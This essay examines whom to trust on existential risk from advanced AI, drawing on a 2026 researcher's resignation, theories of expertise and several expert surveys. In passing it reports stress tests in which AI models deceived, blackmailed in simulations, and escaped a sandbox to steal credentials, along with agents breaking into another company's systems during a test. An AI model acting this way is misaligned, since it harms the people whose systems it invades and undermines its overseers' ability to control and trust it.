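# Who Counts as an Expert on the Risks of Advanced AI

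## Why it is hard to say who the experts are

Some researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and a small community, part of which predates the book, works on the problem full time. Other scientists find the idea far-fetched, and some think nobody can know either way. Most legislators, journalists and voters cannot check the technical arguments themselves, so they have to decide whose judgment to rely on. This is hard because the people who have studied the risk longest are a small group, and many of them were already worried when they joined it.

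### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He had worked for three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. He wrote that both companies were racing toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) and "gambling with our lives." He added that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ..."

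TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) printed the posts with a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Financial Express pointed out that the estimate was his own, not Anthropic's. Hubinger rated the risk from present models low. Coxon also distinguished present models from future ones on CNN, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, saying that today's models might do a lot of damage by hacking but are not intelligent enough to outsmart humanity.

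More support followed within days. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers do believe their technology could cause extinction, and that senior employees are generally more concerned than junior ones. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable." By then Coxon's post had drawn over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

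Many informed people were unimpressed by the warning. A senior Pentagon official dismissed it as a doom loop, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. MyJoyOnline reported that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that the posts had shocked her and that some of it could be marketing. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the extinction arguments "sci-fi" in an interview for Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*.

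BBC reporters spoke to several current and former workers at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, and some laughed. *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, Mesazhi's Albanian account of the BBC's story, includes replies such as "Lol" and "Haaaaaa." A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the new alarm was exaggerated because it lacked detail and evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that models must end up pursuing goals that kill people. But the laughter did not always mean disbelief. Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years and then founded a company for AI safety research, said it was partly because the idea was not new to people at these companies.

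Many people treated Coxon and Hubinger as authorities, and an essay in the British magazine Prospect complained that hardly anyone had asked why. It said commentators simply assumed that the people who make a technology must know best. The essay described Coxon as a junior researcher, while the news site Zeteo included him in a list of nine "top AI researchers and executives." Both descriptions have some basis. Coxon had worked directly on some of the most capable models in existence, which very few people have done. But he told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

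Coxon claimed both that his colleagues hold certain beliefs and that those beliefs are right. He could hear for himself what his colleagues believe, so he is a witness on that point. The BBC's interviews give reason to think he generalized from the part of the industry he knew best, but his testimony about that part is good evidence, especially since Hubinger and Marks confirmed it under their own names. Neither his having worked with those colleagues nor the number of people who read the post settles whether they are right.

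### Four claims inside one

The statement that AI will cause a catastrophe joins together at least four claims. AI has to become far more capable than it is now, within the period under discussion (call this A). Its developers have to fail to control it (B). The AI has to have some practical means of killing people, or of taking power from them, on a vast scale (C). And governments, companies and the public have to fail to stop it in time (D). The probability of the whole is then a product:

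P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B) × P(D, given A, B and C)

A hypothetical example shows why the split matters for expertise. Someone who puts the four probabilities at 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 multiplies them to get 0.10, which is about where Hubinger's estimate begins. A colleague who accepts the first three but puts the chance that institutions fail at 0.1 gets 0.02. Their estimates differ by a factor of five because they disagree about politics, even though they agree on every technical point.

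The product of the four parts is a simplification. It covers only the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* distinguishes this from human misuse, in which a malicious person gets a capable and perhaps perfectly obedient AI to design, say, a set of new viruses. An estimate of the total risk has to include both. The four parts also affect one another, since fast progress leaves institutions less time to react. Still, separating them makes it possible to ask who knows about each one.

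People inside the companies have an advantage in judging the pace of AI, because they see results before anyone else does. Hubinger worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces better AI systems. Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay that internal results had made him more confident that progress could extend into such a process. No outsider could have known those results. But a projection over ten years also depends on the supply of chips, electricity and money, and a pretraining researcher has no particular training in any of these.

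Hubinger and Marks work daily on whether people can control such systems. Financial Express described some of the experiments behind Anthropic's concern, in which models behaved deceptively in stress tests, models resorted to blackmail in simulated settings, and one model broke out of a simulated sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and stole credentials while trying to complete its task. The people who run such tests probably understand the misbehavior of present models better than anyone. But nobody has been able to test their inference from these models to a superintelligence, because no superintelligence exists.

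Judging how AI could cause harm mostly takes expertise from outside AI research, such as knowledge of launch procedures, virology and laboratory practice. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, concluded in 2025 that safeguards in command systems prevented AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, but that this could change if militaries integrated AI into their launch decisions. They were less reassuring about biology. They thought AI could transform the design of synthetic pathogens, though humans would oversee and carry out the attack they described. Coxon has conceded that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios." Guerrero-Saade knows a great deal about how attackers break into computer systems, so his skepticism carries some weight on that means of harm but rather little on the pace of AI research.

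Much of Coxon's argument depends on how institutions will respond, which is a question for political scientists, economists, lawyers and historians. He said in the Axios interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he expected the pressure to race to lead companies to cut corners later. He may well be right, but this is a prediction about how organizations behave under competition, and three years of training language models is little preparation for making it. The politics also moved quickly. Newsit's *Τζέικομπ Κόξον* recounts that within days the heads of rival AI companies had agreed that progress should slow, President Trump had said that a strong and smart president was the only safeguard the United States needed, and China had dismissed the American executives' concerns as scaremongering.

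So Hubinger's 10% is an expert's opinion on one of its four parts and an educated layman's on the others. The same is true of a confident dismissal from a virologist or a security researcher. No course of study covers all four parts, so anyone who gives one number for the whole must rely on fields they don't know.

### Expertise, self-selection, insularity and consensus

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman gave a useful definition of an expert in his paper "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001). Roughly, an expert on a subject has many more true beliefs about it than most people do, has fewer false ones, and can apply this knowledge successfully to new questions. On this definition, whether someone is an expert is a matter of fact, which their reputation may not reflect. Expertise is also always specific to a subject.

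Two groups come up often in the dispute over AI. AI-risk specialists work mainly on catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI, whether at research institutes, in company safety teams or at universities. AI researchers at large publish research on any AI topic, and most of them do not work on catastrophic risk. Hinger is clearly a specialist. Hinton spent decades on other AI research before he publicly took up the subject of catastrophic risk. Coxon is harder to place because his job was to make models more capable and, according to Newsit, he was not a prominent figure among advocates of AI safety.

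Coxon's biography does illustrate self-selection. People choose whether to enter a field or answer a survey, and those who do may hold different opinions from those who do not. Coxon spent his first adult years among London's "rationalists," members of an intellectual movement that had discussed the dangers of AI long before most computer scientists did. OpenAI and Anthropic recruit from a similar pool. Both began with the mission of developing AI in a way that avoids catastrophe, and, as Hindustan Times noted, they attracted many employees who share it. Marks reports that developers are afraid, but some of them may have been afraid before they took their jobs. The people who replied to Coxon's post in agreement were self-selected twice, because they also chose to reply.

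Insularity is a group's habit of reading, citing, hiring and trusting mainly its own members. Coxon said that he decided on his own to leave, and then asked friends and people in the AI safety community for advice. Some of them later spread his statements, as did a network of researchers at nonprofits who had long warned of catastrophe. Supporters of rapid AI development took this for an organized campaign, but it looks just as much like what anyone does before a frightening decision. One such episode is poor evidence of insularity, which would have to be shown by whom the group cites and hires over many years.

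A consensus is wide agreement within a particular group, which people often forget to name. When Coxon told the magazine WIRED of a "consensus" that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity," he was speaking of his colleagues at Anthropic. AI researchers at large have no such agreement. In surveys, their estimates of the chance of extinction ran from almost nothing to certainty, and the commentator Richard Hanania concluded that the field cannot agree on anything. Even when agreement is real, its value as evidence depends on how it came about. A hundred people who reached the same answer separately are stronger evidence than a hundred who came together because they already shared it, since in the second group the hundredth person's opinion tells an outsider much less than the first's.

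### Goldman's problem

Goldman's paper is about a layperson faced with two apparent experts who contradict each other. She does not know enough to settle the matter herself, but Goldman thought she could still have grounds for choosing between them, and he listed five kinds of evidence she can use without becoming an expert. All five are available on AI risk, but they are harder to use there than in most disputes.

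1. The arguments that the rivals give. Much of what experts say is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only people with the right training can judge whether it is true. A listener can still notice who answers objections and who avoids them, and take skill in the exchange as an indirect sign of knowledge. The trouble with AI risk is that the disputed premises concern machines nobody has built, so a quick debater can keep an answer ready for every objection without ever having to face a test.

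2. The agreement of other experts. Numbers count for something, but Goldman warned that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's word if they would have believed him whether he was right or wrong. In a community as small and closely connected as that of the AI-risk specialists, an outsider can hardly tell which of the people who agree have checked the argument for themselves.

3. Credentials, and the appraisals that other experts give. A medical degree shows that people who know medicine have examined the holder. No degree or license certifies that its holder can judge the probability of human extinction from AI, and Hinton's Nobel prize honors something else, his part in making the technology work. Appraisals by colleagues have a similar weakness, because the people best placed to judge an AI-risk specialist are other specialists, who mostly share the belief in dispute.

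4. Interests and biases. If one expert gains from being believed and the other does not, a layperson has a reason to prefer the second. Here nearly everyone has something to gain. Coxon left two months before any of his stock in Anthropic would have vested, and he made a point of saying so; but Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* observed that book deals, podcast appearances and jobs at lobby groups await people who speak out against AI companies. Employees who laugh at the warnings have salaries and shares that a slowdown would threaten. A layperson who discounts everyone with a motive will soon have nobody left to listen to.

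5. Track records, that is, past predictions compared with what happened. Goldman thought this might be the layperson's best evidence, because a prediction that only an astronomer could make, such as the date of an eclipse, is one that anybody can check when the day comes. Extinction does not allow that kind of check. Suppose that everyone is still alive in September 2036. A forecaster who had said 10% would have expected this nine times in ten, and one who had said 1% would have expected it ninety-nine times in a hundred, so survival hardly separates them, and if the worst happened no one would be left to keep score.

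The last difficulty is only partial. People who worry about AI have also made predictions about nearer events, such as what models would be able to do by a given year and whether they would evade their developers' controls, and a layperson can compare those predictions with what happened. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coxon called such events "warning shots." Reasonable people disagree about whether somebody who foresaw an incident of that kind deserves more trust about extinction. The answer depends on how much the two predictions have in common.

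People who have to choose anyway have defended five answers. The most direct is to trust the AI-risk specialists, who know the arguments best and have spent years looking for flaws in them. People who suspect that the specialists held their views before studying the subject may prefer to ask AI researchers at large, who know the technology and did not choose their careers out of fear of it. A third answer is to drop subject knowledge as the main test and ask superforecasters, people whose past forecasts of world events were among the most accurate in scored tournaments. A fourth is that no one is an expert on this probability, so a percentage from Hubinger or anybody else is a guess. The fifth is to divide the claim into parts and ask scholars from many disciplines to each judge the part they have studied.

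## The case for trusting those who study the risk

AI-risk specialists' first argument for their own expertise is that they have worked on the question for years, while most of their critics work on something else. They have heard the usual objections many times and have written answers to them. Some also run experiments that bear on the question, such as Anthropic's stress tests.

There is some evidence that specialists change their minds as they study the risk, which is a reason to give weight to their years of study. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reported the answers of 75 researchers on AI safety and governance. Since entering the field, 69% said they had lowered their probability for the scenario that most readers remember from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which a single hostile system quickly becomes able to take over the world. Clarke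 and colleagues caution that some may only have come to think that a different disaster would happen first. Even so, researchers who merely repeated their field's founding text would not have lowered their estimates in such numbers.

Specialists also argue that building AI and foreseeing its effects are different skills. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines* (2021), compared relying on AI developers for forecasts to relying on solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. Such companies have some of the relevant knowledge, but forecasting is not their job. The comparison is a fair reply to the view that only the builders' opinion counts, but it does less to show that the specialists are the right people to ask instead. Climate scientists check their models against new temperature measurements every year, but nobody can measure how close we are to an unprecedented catastrophe.

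### Karnofsky's case for not waiting

Karnofsky was then co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. His essay is about when "transformative AI" will arrive, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. These forecasts address only capability, the first of the four parts of the risk claim. But he went on to ask what people should do when no body of experts can confirm or refute a claim like this, and that question applies to all four parts.

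He conceded at the outset that no expert consensus supported his figures in the way that climate scientists support action on emissions, though none contradicted them. His topics, he wrote, "simply have no 'field' of experts devoted to studying them." He listed the questions behind his estimate, which no single job or credential covers. Comparing AI models with brains takes neuroscience, judging whether economic growth could explode takes economic history, and making an estimate from almost no information takes philosophy and probability theory. He doubted that the subject would ever be a natural academic discipline, because forecasting AI is more like predicting an election than like political science.

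Karnofsky then presented the skeptic's case. The claim sounds too wild, and it flatters the people who make it by placing them at the turning point of history. The discussion is "small, homogeneous and insular." So the skeptic asks him to come back when hundreds or thousands of experts have criticized one another's work and reached agreement. Karnofsky sympathized with all of this except the request to wait. He answered that there isn't time, that publicity is the best way to find the flaw in the argument, and that anyone who always waits for consensus will never be early to anything important.

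The argument from time looks circular, because the skeptic also doubts that little time remains. But one of Karnofsky's sources, a report by Tom Davidson, supports it without the detailed arguments about brains and computing power. Davidson estimated the odds of transformative AI using only how long people had been trying to build it, how much they had invested and whether they had succeeded yet. He got 20% by 2100, far below Karnofsky's two-thirds, but 8% by 2036, which is close to Karnofsky's figure. A skeptic who accepts only this crude estimate would therefore still see about one chance in twelve that transformative AI arrives within fifteen years, quite possibly before a new field has matured. (Davidson's report also came from Open Philanthropy, so it is not an independent check.) The argument shows that waiting is risky, but not that the specialists are right about what happens afterward.

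Governments also face this difficulty on issues other than AI. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, pointed out that politics moves faster than scientific agreement on matters such as whether British beef is safe to eat. Officials therefore have to decide who counts as an expert before "the dust has settled." Collins and Evans took this as a reason to work out what expertise consists of, not to assume that whoever raises an alarm first is an expert.

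Karnofsky's argument from publicity is based on Cunningham's Law, an internet joke that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. He and his colleagues took their ideas to AI researchers and economists, but they could not state the case precisely enough for anyone to refute it. So they wrote long technical reports and commissioned outside reviews, and Karnofsky ended up believing the hypothesis more strongly. He acknowledged that the people with devastating counterarguments might find it too silly to answer, and thought the remedy was to make the hypothesis better known.

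Simon and Vasco took up the invitation in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (2022). They looked for faults in the essay as part of an organized challenge, and judged its forecasts reasonable. When they fitted probability curves to the three sources that gave numbers, they got a chance of transformative AI between 8% and 25% by 2036, and between 11% and 42% by 2060. The 2060 range is somewhat below Karnofsky's 50%, but they thought his figure defensible. They complained that he had not defined transformative AI clearly enough for anyone to check the prediction, or explained how much weight he gave to each source. Six of the nine sources came from his own organization. They also wondered whether he had missed research published in Chinese.

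The critique is weakest in its treatment of the outside reviews. Simon and Vasco listed the reviewers and called them credible, but did not analyze their reviews. The list does show that university philosophers and economists reviewed some of the reports. The seven reviewers of the report that compared AI models with brains included someone at an institute for the study of humanity's long-term future, someone funded by a grant for AI safety research, a member of DeepMind's safety team and someone visiting Anthropic. Nobody outside had reviewed the report on whether past predictions about AI were overblown, the one a suspicious reader would most want checked. Karnofsky disclosed this gap only after an earlier version of the critique recommended doing so.

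So publicity did produce a small correction. But the critics published on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk. They were not the hostile experts Karnofsky hoped to draw out. His remedy has been tested much more fully since Coxon's post, and skeptics such as Fraser and Guerrero-Saade have answered in public, though briefly. Still, a lack of decisive rebuttals is weak support for the specialists, since no experiment can yet refute them. Publicity may also do harm. Simon and Vasco noted that confident forecasts of imminent AI could make developers cut safety work to build it first, although they thought Karnofsky's relatively late dates were unlikely to have that effect.

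His last argument, against always waiting for consensus, came from his earlier work at GiveWell, which recommends charities based on rigorous trials. Critics used to tell him that this standard would exclude some of the best opportunities, and he came to agree. He wrote that some risk of self-delusion is acceptable "in exchange for doing the right thing when it counts most." The problem with acting before there is consensus is the number of false alarms. If a hundred small groups each warn of a different catastrophe and three are right, a government that acts on every warning will catch those three but also act on ninety-seven mistakes, while one that waits for consensus will be late for all three.

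Karnofsky's safeguard was to investigate first, as far as is practical, and then act if the only remaining objection is the lack of consensus. That is sensible advice for a foundation with a research staff, but it is less useful to a legislator who, like Goldman's layperson, cannot assess the arguments. Karnofsky's reasons support her paying for independent checks and taking inexpensive precautions, but they give her no particular reason to adopt the specialists' probability as her own.

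### How far the field has grown

The skeptic in Karnofsky's essay wanted hundreds or thousands of experts, and on a simple count they now exist. By one estimate, about 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, nearly half of them on nontechnical subjects such as policy. Published research has grown faster. At the three leading machine-learning conferences, safety papers made up 0.7% of accepted papers in 2021 and 8.3% in 2026, a rise from 31 papers to 999 with one of this year's conferences still to come. (A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so the figures are approximate.)

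The field has also become more open. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at these conferences were linked to a known safety organization or funder. In 2026, about 150 of 954 were, so most of the growth has come from researchers outside the old community.

However, the growth recorded at conferences is in engineering research on existing models, which is not quite what the skeptic asked for. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 are about interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, and 457 are about training models to behave as intended. Eight are about strategy and forecasting, though conference counts understate this work because it mostly appears in reports and blog posts. Someone can spend a career making image classifiers harder to fool without forming a view on human extinction. The number of people who have closely examined the catastrophe claim has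 probably grown much more slowly than the number who publish on safety.

The small number of people who study AI risk would not by itself disqualify them as experts. Collins and Evans observed that a dispute in a specialized science often involves only a dozen scientists or half a dozen research groups, whom they called the core-set, and that nobody else is in a position to settle it. But a core-set includes the people on both sides who do relevant research. Many of the best-known skeptics of AI catastrophe work on other things, so the skeptical side has far fewer full-time researchers.

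### Doing the work and discussing it

Collins and Evans divided expertise into two main kinds. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, and interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work competently without being able to do it. *Virtual diversity* (Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo, 2024) explains that people acquire interactional expertise through long immersion in a group's conversation, and that it lets them make sound technical judgments. Technical managers and sports coaches have it. One test for it is to have an outsider try to pass as a member of the group while a real member asks the questions.

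Collins's best example is himself. He spent years among physicists who search for gravitational waves and, according to a book review in American Scientist, learned to discuss the subject in a way that passes for expertise, though he could neither run the experiments nor do the mathematics. A reviewer in Physics World thought Collins and Evans made too much of this, and argued that a physicist from another specialty would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who had only learned to talk about them.

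On this view, AI-risk specialists know things that outsiders cannot learn by reading. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews with 17 of them, started from the observation that many of the field's ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. People can learn those ideas only by immersing themselves in the field. But outsiders have also had no chance to criticize arguments that nobody has written down.

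How much expertise the specialists have differs a lot between the four parts of the risk claim:

- **The pace of AI (A).** Specialists who train or test models at the companies have contributory expertise in what current systems can do. Those elsewhere mostly have the interactional kind, which may well be enough to read the results correctly. Neither amounts to practice in forecasting ten years ahead, and how well specialists' past predictions turned out is a separate matter.

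- **Whether developers can control it (B).** Here the specialists are at their strongest, because looking for deception in a model, or training it out, is the work itself. But they have done it only on present models, and interactional expertise cannot fill the gap, because it comes from talking to practitioners and superintelligence has none. A person fluent in arguments about superintelligence has learned the language of other people who argue about it.

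- **The means of harm (C).** Most specialists have neither kind of expertise in virology or nuclear command. Some do work in biosecurity, and others could become competent by spending a few years among virologists. Reading up on the subject for a month would not be immersion in Collins and Evans's sense.

- **Whether institutions stop it (D).** Researchers on AI governance can claim contributory expertise in analyzing policy, but the technical specialists cannot.

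The boundary between the two kinds of expertise is unclear in fields where the work consists of talk. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) admitted that they still could not say where it lies in a case such as literary criticism. The same problem arises with much of the writing on AI risk. The people who produce it certainly contribute to a debate, but it is hard to say whether they have practical knowledge of anything beyond it.

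The same sociologists asked who should decide which kinds of expertise a problem needs. After the Chernobyl accident, government scientists treated the contamination of hill farms in Cumbria, in northern England, as a matter of radioactive isotopes, soil and vegetation, and overlooked the farmers, who knew how sheep graze. Collins and colleagues would leave the choice of expertise to people who can do the relevant work, joined by social scientists who have studied expertise. By that standard, AI-risk specialists belong on any panel that assesses the danger, but they should not choose all of its other members.

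### What specialists answer when asked for a number

In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk research, surveyed attendees on the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine people agreed to let the organizers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

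These figures need careful reading because the question did not mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. People also understood "disempowerment" differently. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad in itself. The organizers warned that the respondents were self-selected, probably skewed toward people who had already concluded that the risks deserve attention, and that leaving out everyone who withheld consent added further bias.

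The leaders agreed much more closely about timing. Their median estimate of the year by which AGI would be as likely as not was 2033, with AGI defined as AI able to automate over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and none was later than 2045. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more danger, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences over timing account for about 6% of the variation in their estimates of risk. Most of their disagreement about risk must come from what they expect to happen once such AI exists, which nobody has experienced.

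Earlier surveys found a similar spread. In August 2020, Clarke and colleagues sent 135 researchers a survey that asked them to suppose AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have caused it. The scenarios included a hostile superintelligence, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. The median probabilities for the five were nearly equal, between 10% and 12.5%, but for every scenario at least one respondent gave 70% or more. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, 20%, and most of these had no public write-up. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

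In May 2021 Rob Bensinger published *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, which reported answers from 44 of the roughly 117 people he approached. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI. He asked how likely it was that the future would turn out drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%, and answers ranged from about 2% to 96%. Clarke's group had also asked about the total risk from AI, including war and misuse. That broader question should have produced a higher figure, but the median was only 10%.

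The results differ partly because different people replied. Among respondents who named an employer, nearly one in five in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with one in 43 in Clarke's. The MIRI respondents in Bensinger's survey gave an average answer of 80%. The answer format may also explain some of the gap, since Clarke's survey had respondents choose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. The typical answer can triple between two surveys of overlapping groups within a year, so no single median is a very reliable measure of the field's opinion.

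Bensinger also published a prediction he had made in 2017 that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organizations would put the chance of such an outcome from unsolved technical problems above 10%. Only 11 of the 19 who fit his description did. Bensinger knew the field from the inside and still overestimated how worried his colleagues were, which is a reason for some caution about Coxon's account of what his own colleagues believe.

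The specialists agree that the risk matters, but not on how large it is. Even the lowest answer in February 2026, 5%, would be an intolerable risk for a nuclear reactor or a new drug. Someone who answers 5% thinks a catastrophe is nineteen times less likely than not, while someone who answers 95% thinks it is nineteen times more likely than not, so they hardly share one expert opinion. Collins and colleagues hold that politicians are free to reject expert advice but must not misrepresent how strong the consensus behind it is. A minister can truthfully say that the people who study this risk consider it serious, but if she says that experts put it at 25%, she is presenting the middle of a very wide range as an agreed finding.

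## The case for asking AI researchers at large

People who distrust the specialists can ask AI researchers at large, who build and test AI systems for a living and so know how models learn and where they fail. This group is also far larger. A team at University College London (UCL) found 165,226 people who had written AI papers in a single online archive from 2020 to early 2024, whereas about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025.

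The strongest reason to trust AI researchers at large as judges is that few of them seem to have taken up AI out of fear. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed authors from leading AI conferences in 2023, and only about 10% said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. The figure comes from AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defense of the survey that Katja Grace, who leads it, published in October 2025. If researchers with no prior commitment to the idea that AI is dangerous also see a serious danger, self-selection cannot fully explain why the specialists believe in it. But two large surveys of these researchers seem to have opposite results.

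### A median of 10%

AI Impacts asked researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the group invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It received 2,052 responses and analyzed 1,580, after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake.

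The group asked its best-known question in three versions. In the most general, respondents estimated how likely it was that further progress in AI would lead to human extinction or to "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The other two versions limited the question to a loss of control over AI or to the next hundred years. Across all three, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median of 25%, but they were answering a broader question.

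The median for the general question was 5% in 2023, so it seems to have doubled in about a year, but opinion probably shifted less than that. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once just over half of them choose 10% or more. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that this share was already between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the question. A moderate change of opinion, or a somewhat different group of respondents, could have raised it above half.

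The invitations also missed many people like Coxon and Hubinger. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because it finds the people it invites through venues where those companies publish less and less. If Coxon is right about his former colleagues, including more of them would raise the figures.

### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4,260 replies to a survey that the UCL team ran in June and July 2024. One question, which people answered in their own words rather than with a probability, was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect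 on jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control came to 4.0%, and existential risk to 3.4%.

RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not." This goes further than the data allow, because the answers were split among 51 categories and every worry got a small share. Only 1.3% of answers mentioned harm to the environment and 4.5% mentioned bias, but that doesn't mean the other researchers were unconcerned about those problems. Ananya Karanam, one of the survey's authors, wrote that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story," since a larger group worried about the control of future advanced AI.

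Researchers can take the chance of an eventual AI catastrophe seriously and still worry more about misinformation. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave a median probability of 10% for catastrophe. When asked about the next thirty years, 83% said that AI making it easy to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% said so of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The UCL team found roughly the same order of concern.

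The two surveys also group risks differently. The UCL survey probably counted someone who most feared a terrorist with an AI-designed virus under malicious use. The same person could have included that risk in the probability they gave AI Impacts, whose general question covers extinction from any kind of AI advance.

In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought that the risks were greater. This is harder to reconcile with the AI Impacts results. If about half of all AI researchers really see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, many of them must also think the benefits are enormous. Or they may have thought of today's AI when they weighed risks against benefits, and of AI in the distant future when AI Impacts asked about extinction. They also may not hold the 10% estimate very firmly, and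 may not act on it as they would on a 10% chance that a bridge will collapse.

The UCL results give some evidence about the company researchers whom AI Impacts missed. According to Karanam, the share most worried about existential risk was about the same in industry as in universities, and O'Donovan and colleagues found that people in companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much. These findings do not fit Coxon's account of his colleagues. But "industry" includes many firms other than the few that build the most advanced models, so Coxon could still be right about Anthropic.

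Researchers' worries also depended on what they expected AI to become. Of the UCL respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 5% of this group worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 10% of those who disagreed, compared with 2% of those who agreed. Some of the disagreement among AI researchers about danger is therefore about capability, the first of the four parts of the risk claim.

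### How much the wording matters

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was one of the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take its survey in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective," and argued that such questions promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking researchers for a probability. They think it treats researchers as if they had special access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are.

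AI Impacts' own results show that wording can shift forecasts by decades. In the 2024 round, it asked when there would be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence," defined as machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 2042. It also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, which sounds like much the same thing, and the answer was 2098. AI Impacts does not know why the dates are 56 years apart, but it suspects that the definitions and the form of the questions contribute.

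Grace's FAQ discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people read examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then estimated the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X." Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than when they gave percentages. Grace replies that she knows of only one such finding, and that someone who means 0.0001% would naturally enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a reasonable defense of the median, but it doesn't show that a person who writes 5% means anything as definite as one chance in twenty.

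AI Impacts tested several wordings of its extinction question. In 2023, each respondent got one of three versions at random, plus a separate question about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)." The median answer was 5% for three of the four questions and 10% for the other. This is good evidence that the exact phrasing matters little, but it does not answer Dietterich, because every version brings up extinction. The UCL survey is the better guide to how many researchers mention extinction without a prompt, and few do.

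Still, a researcher who thinks human extinction from AI is absurd can enter 0%, and a suggestive question alone is unlikely to have moved half the respondents to 10% or more. Grace adds that about half the respondents had answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up.

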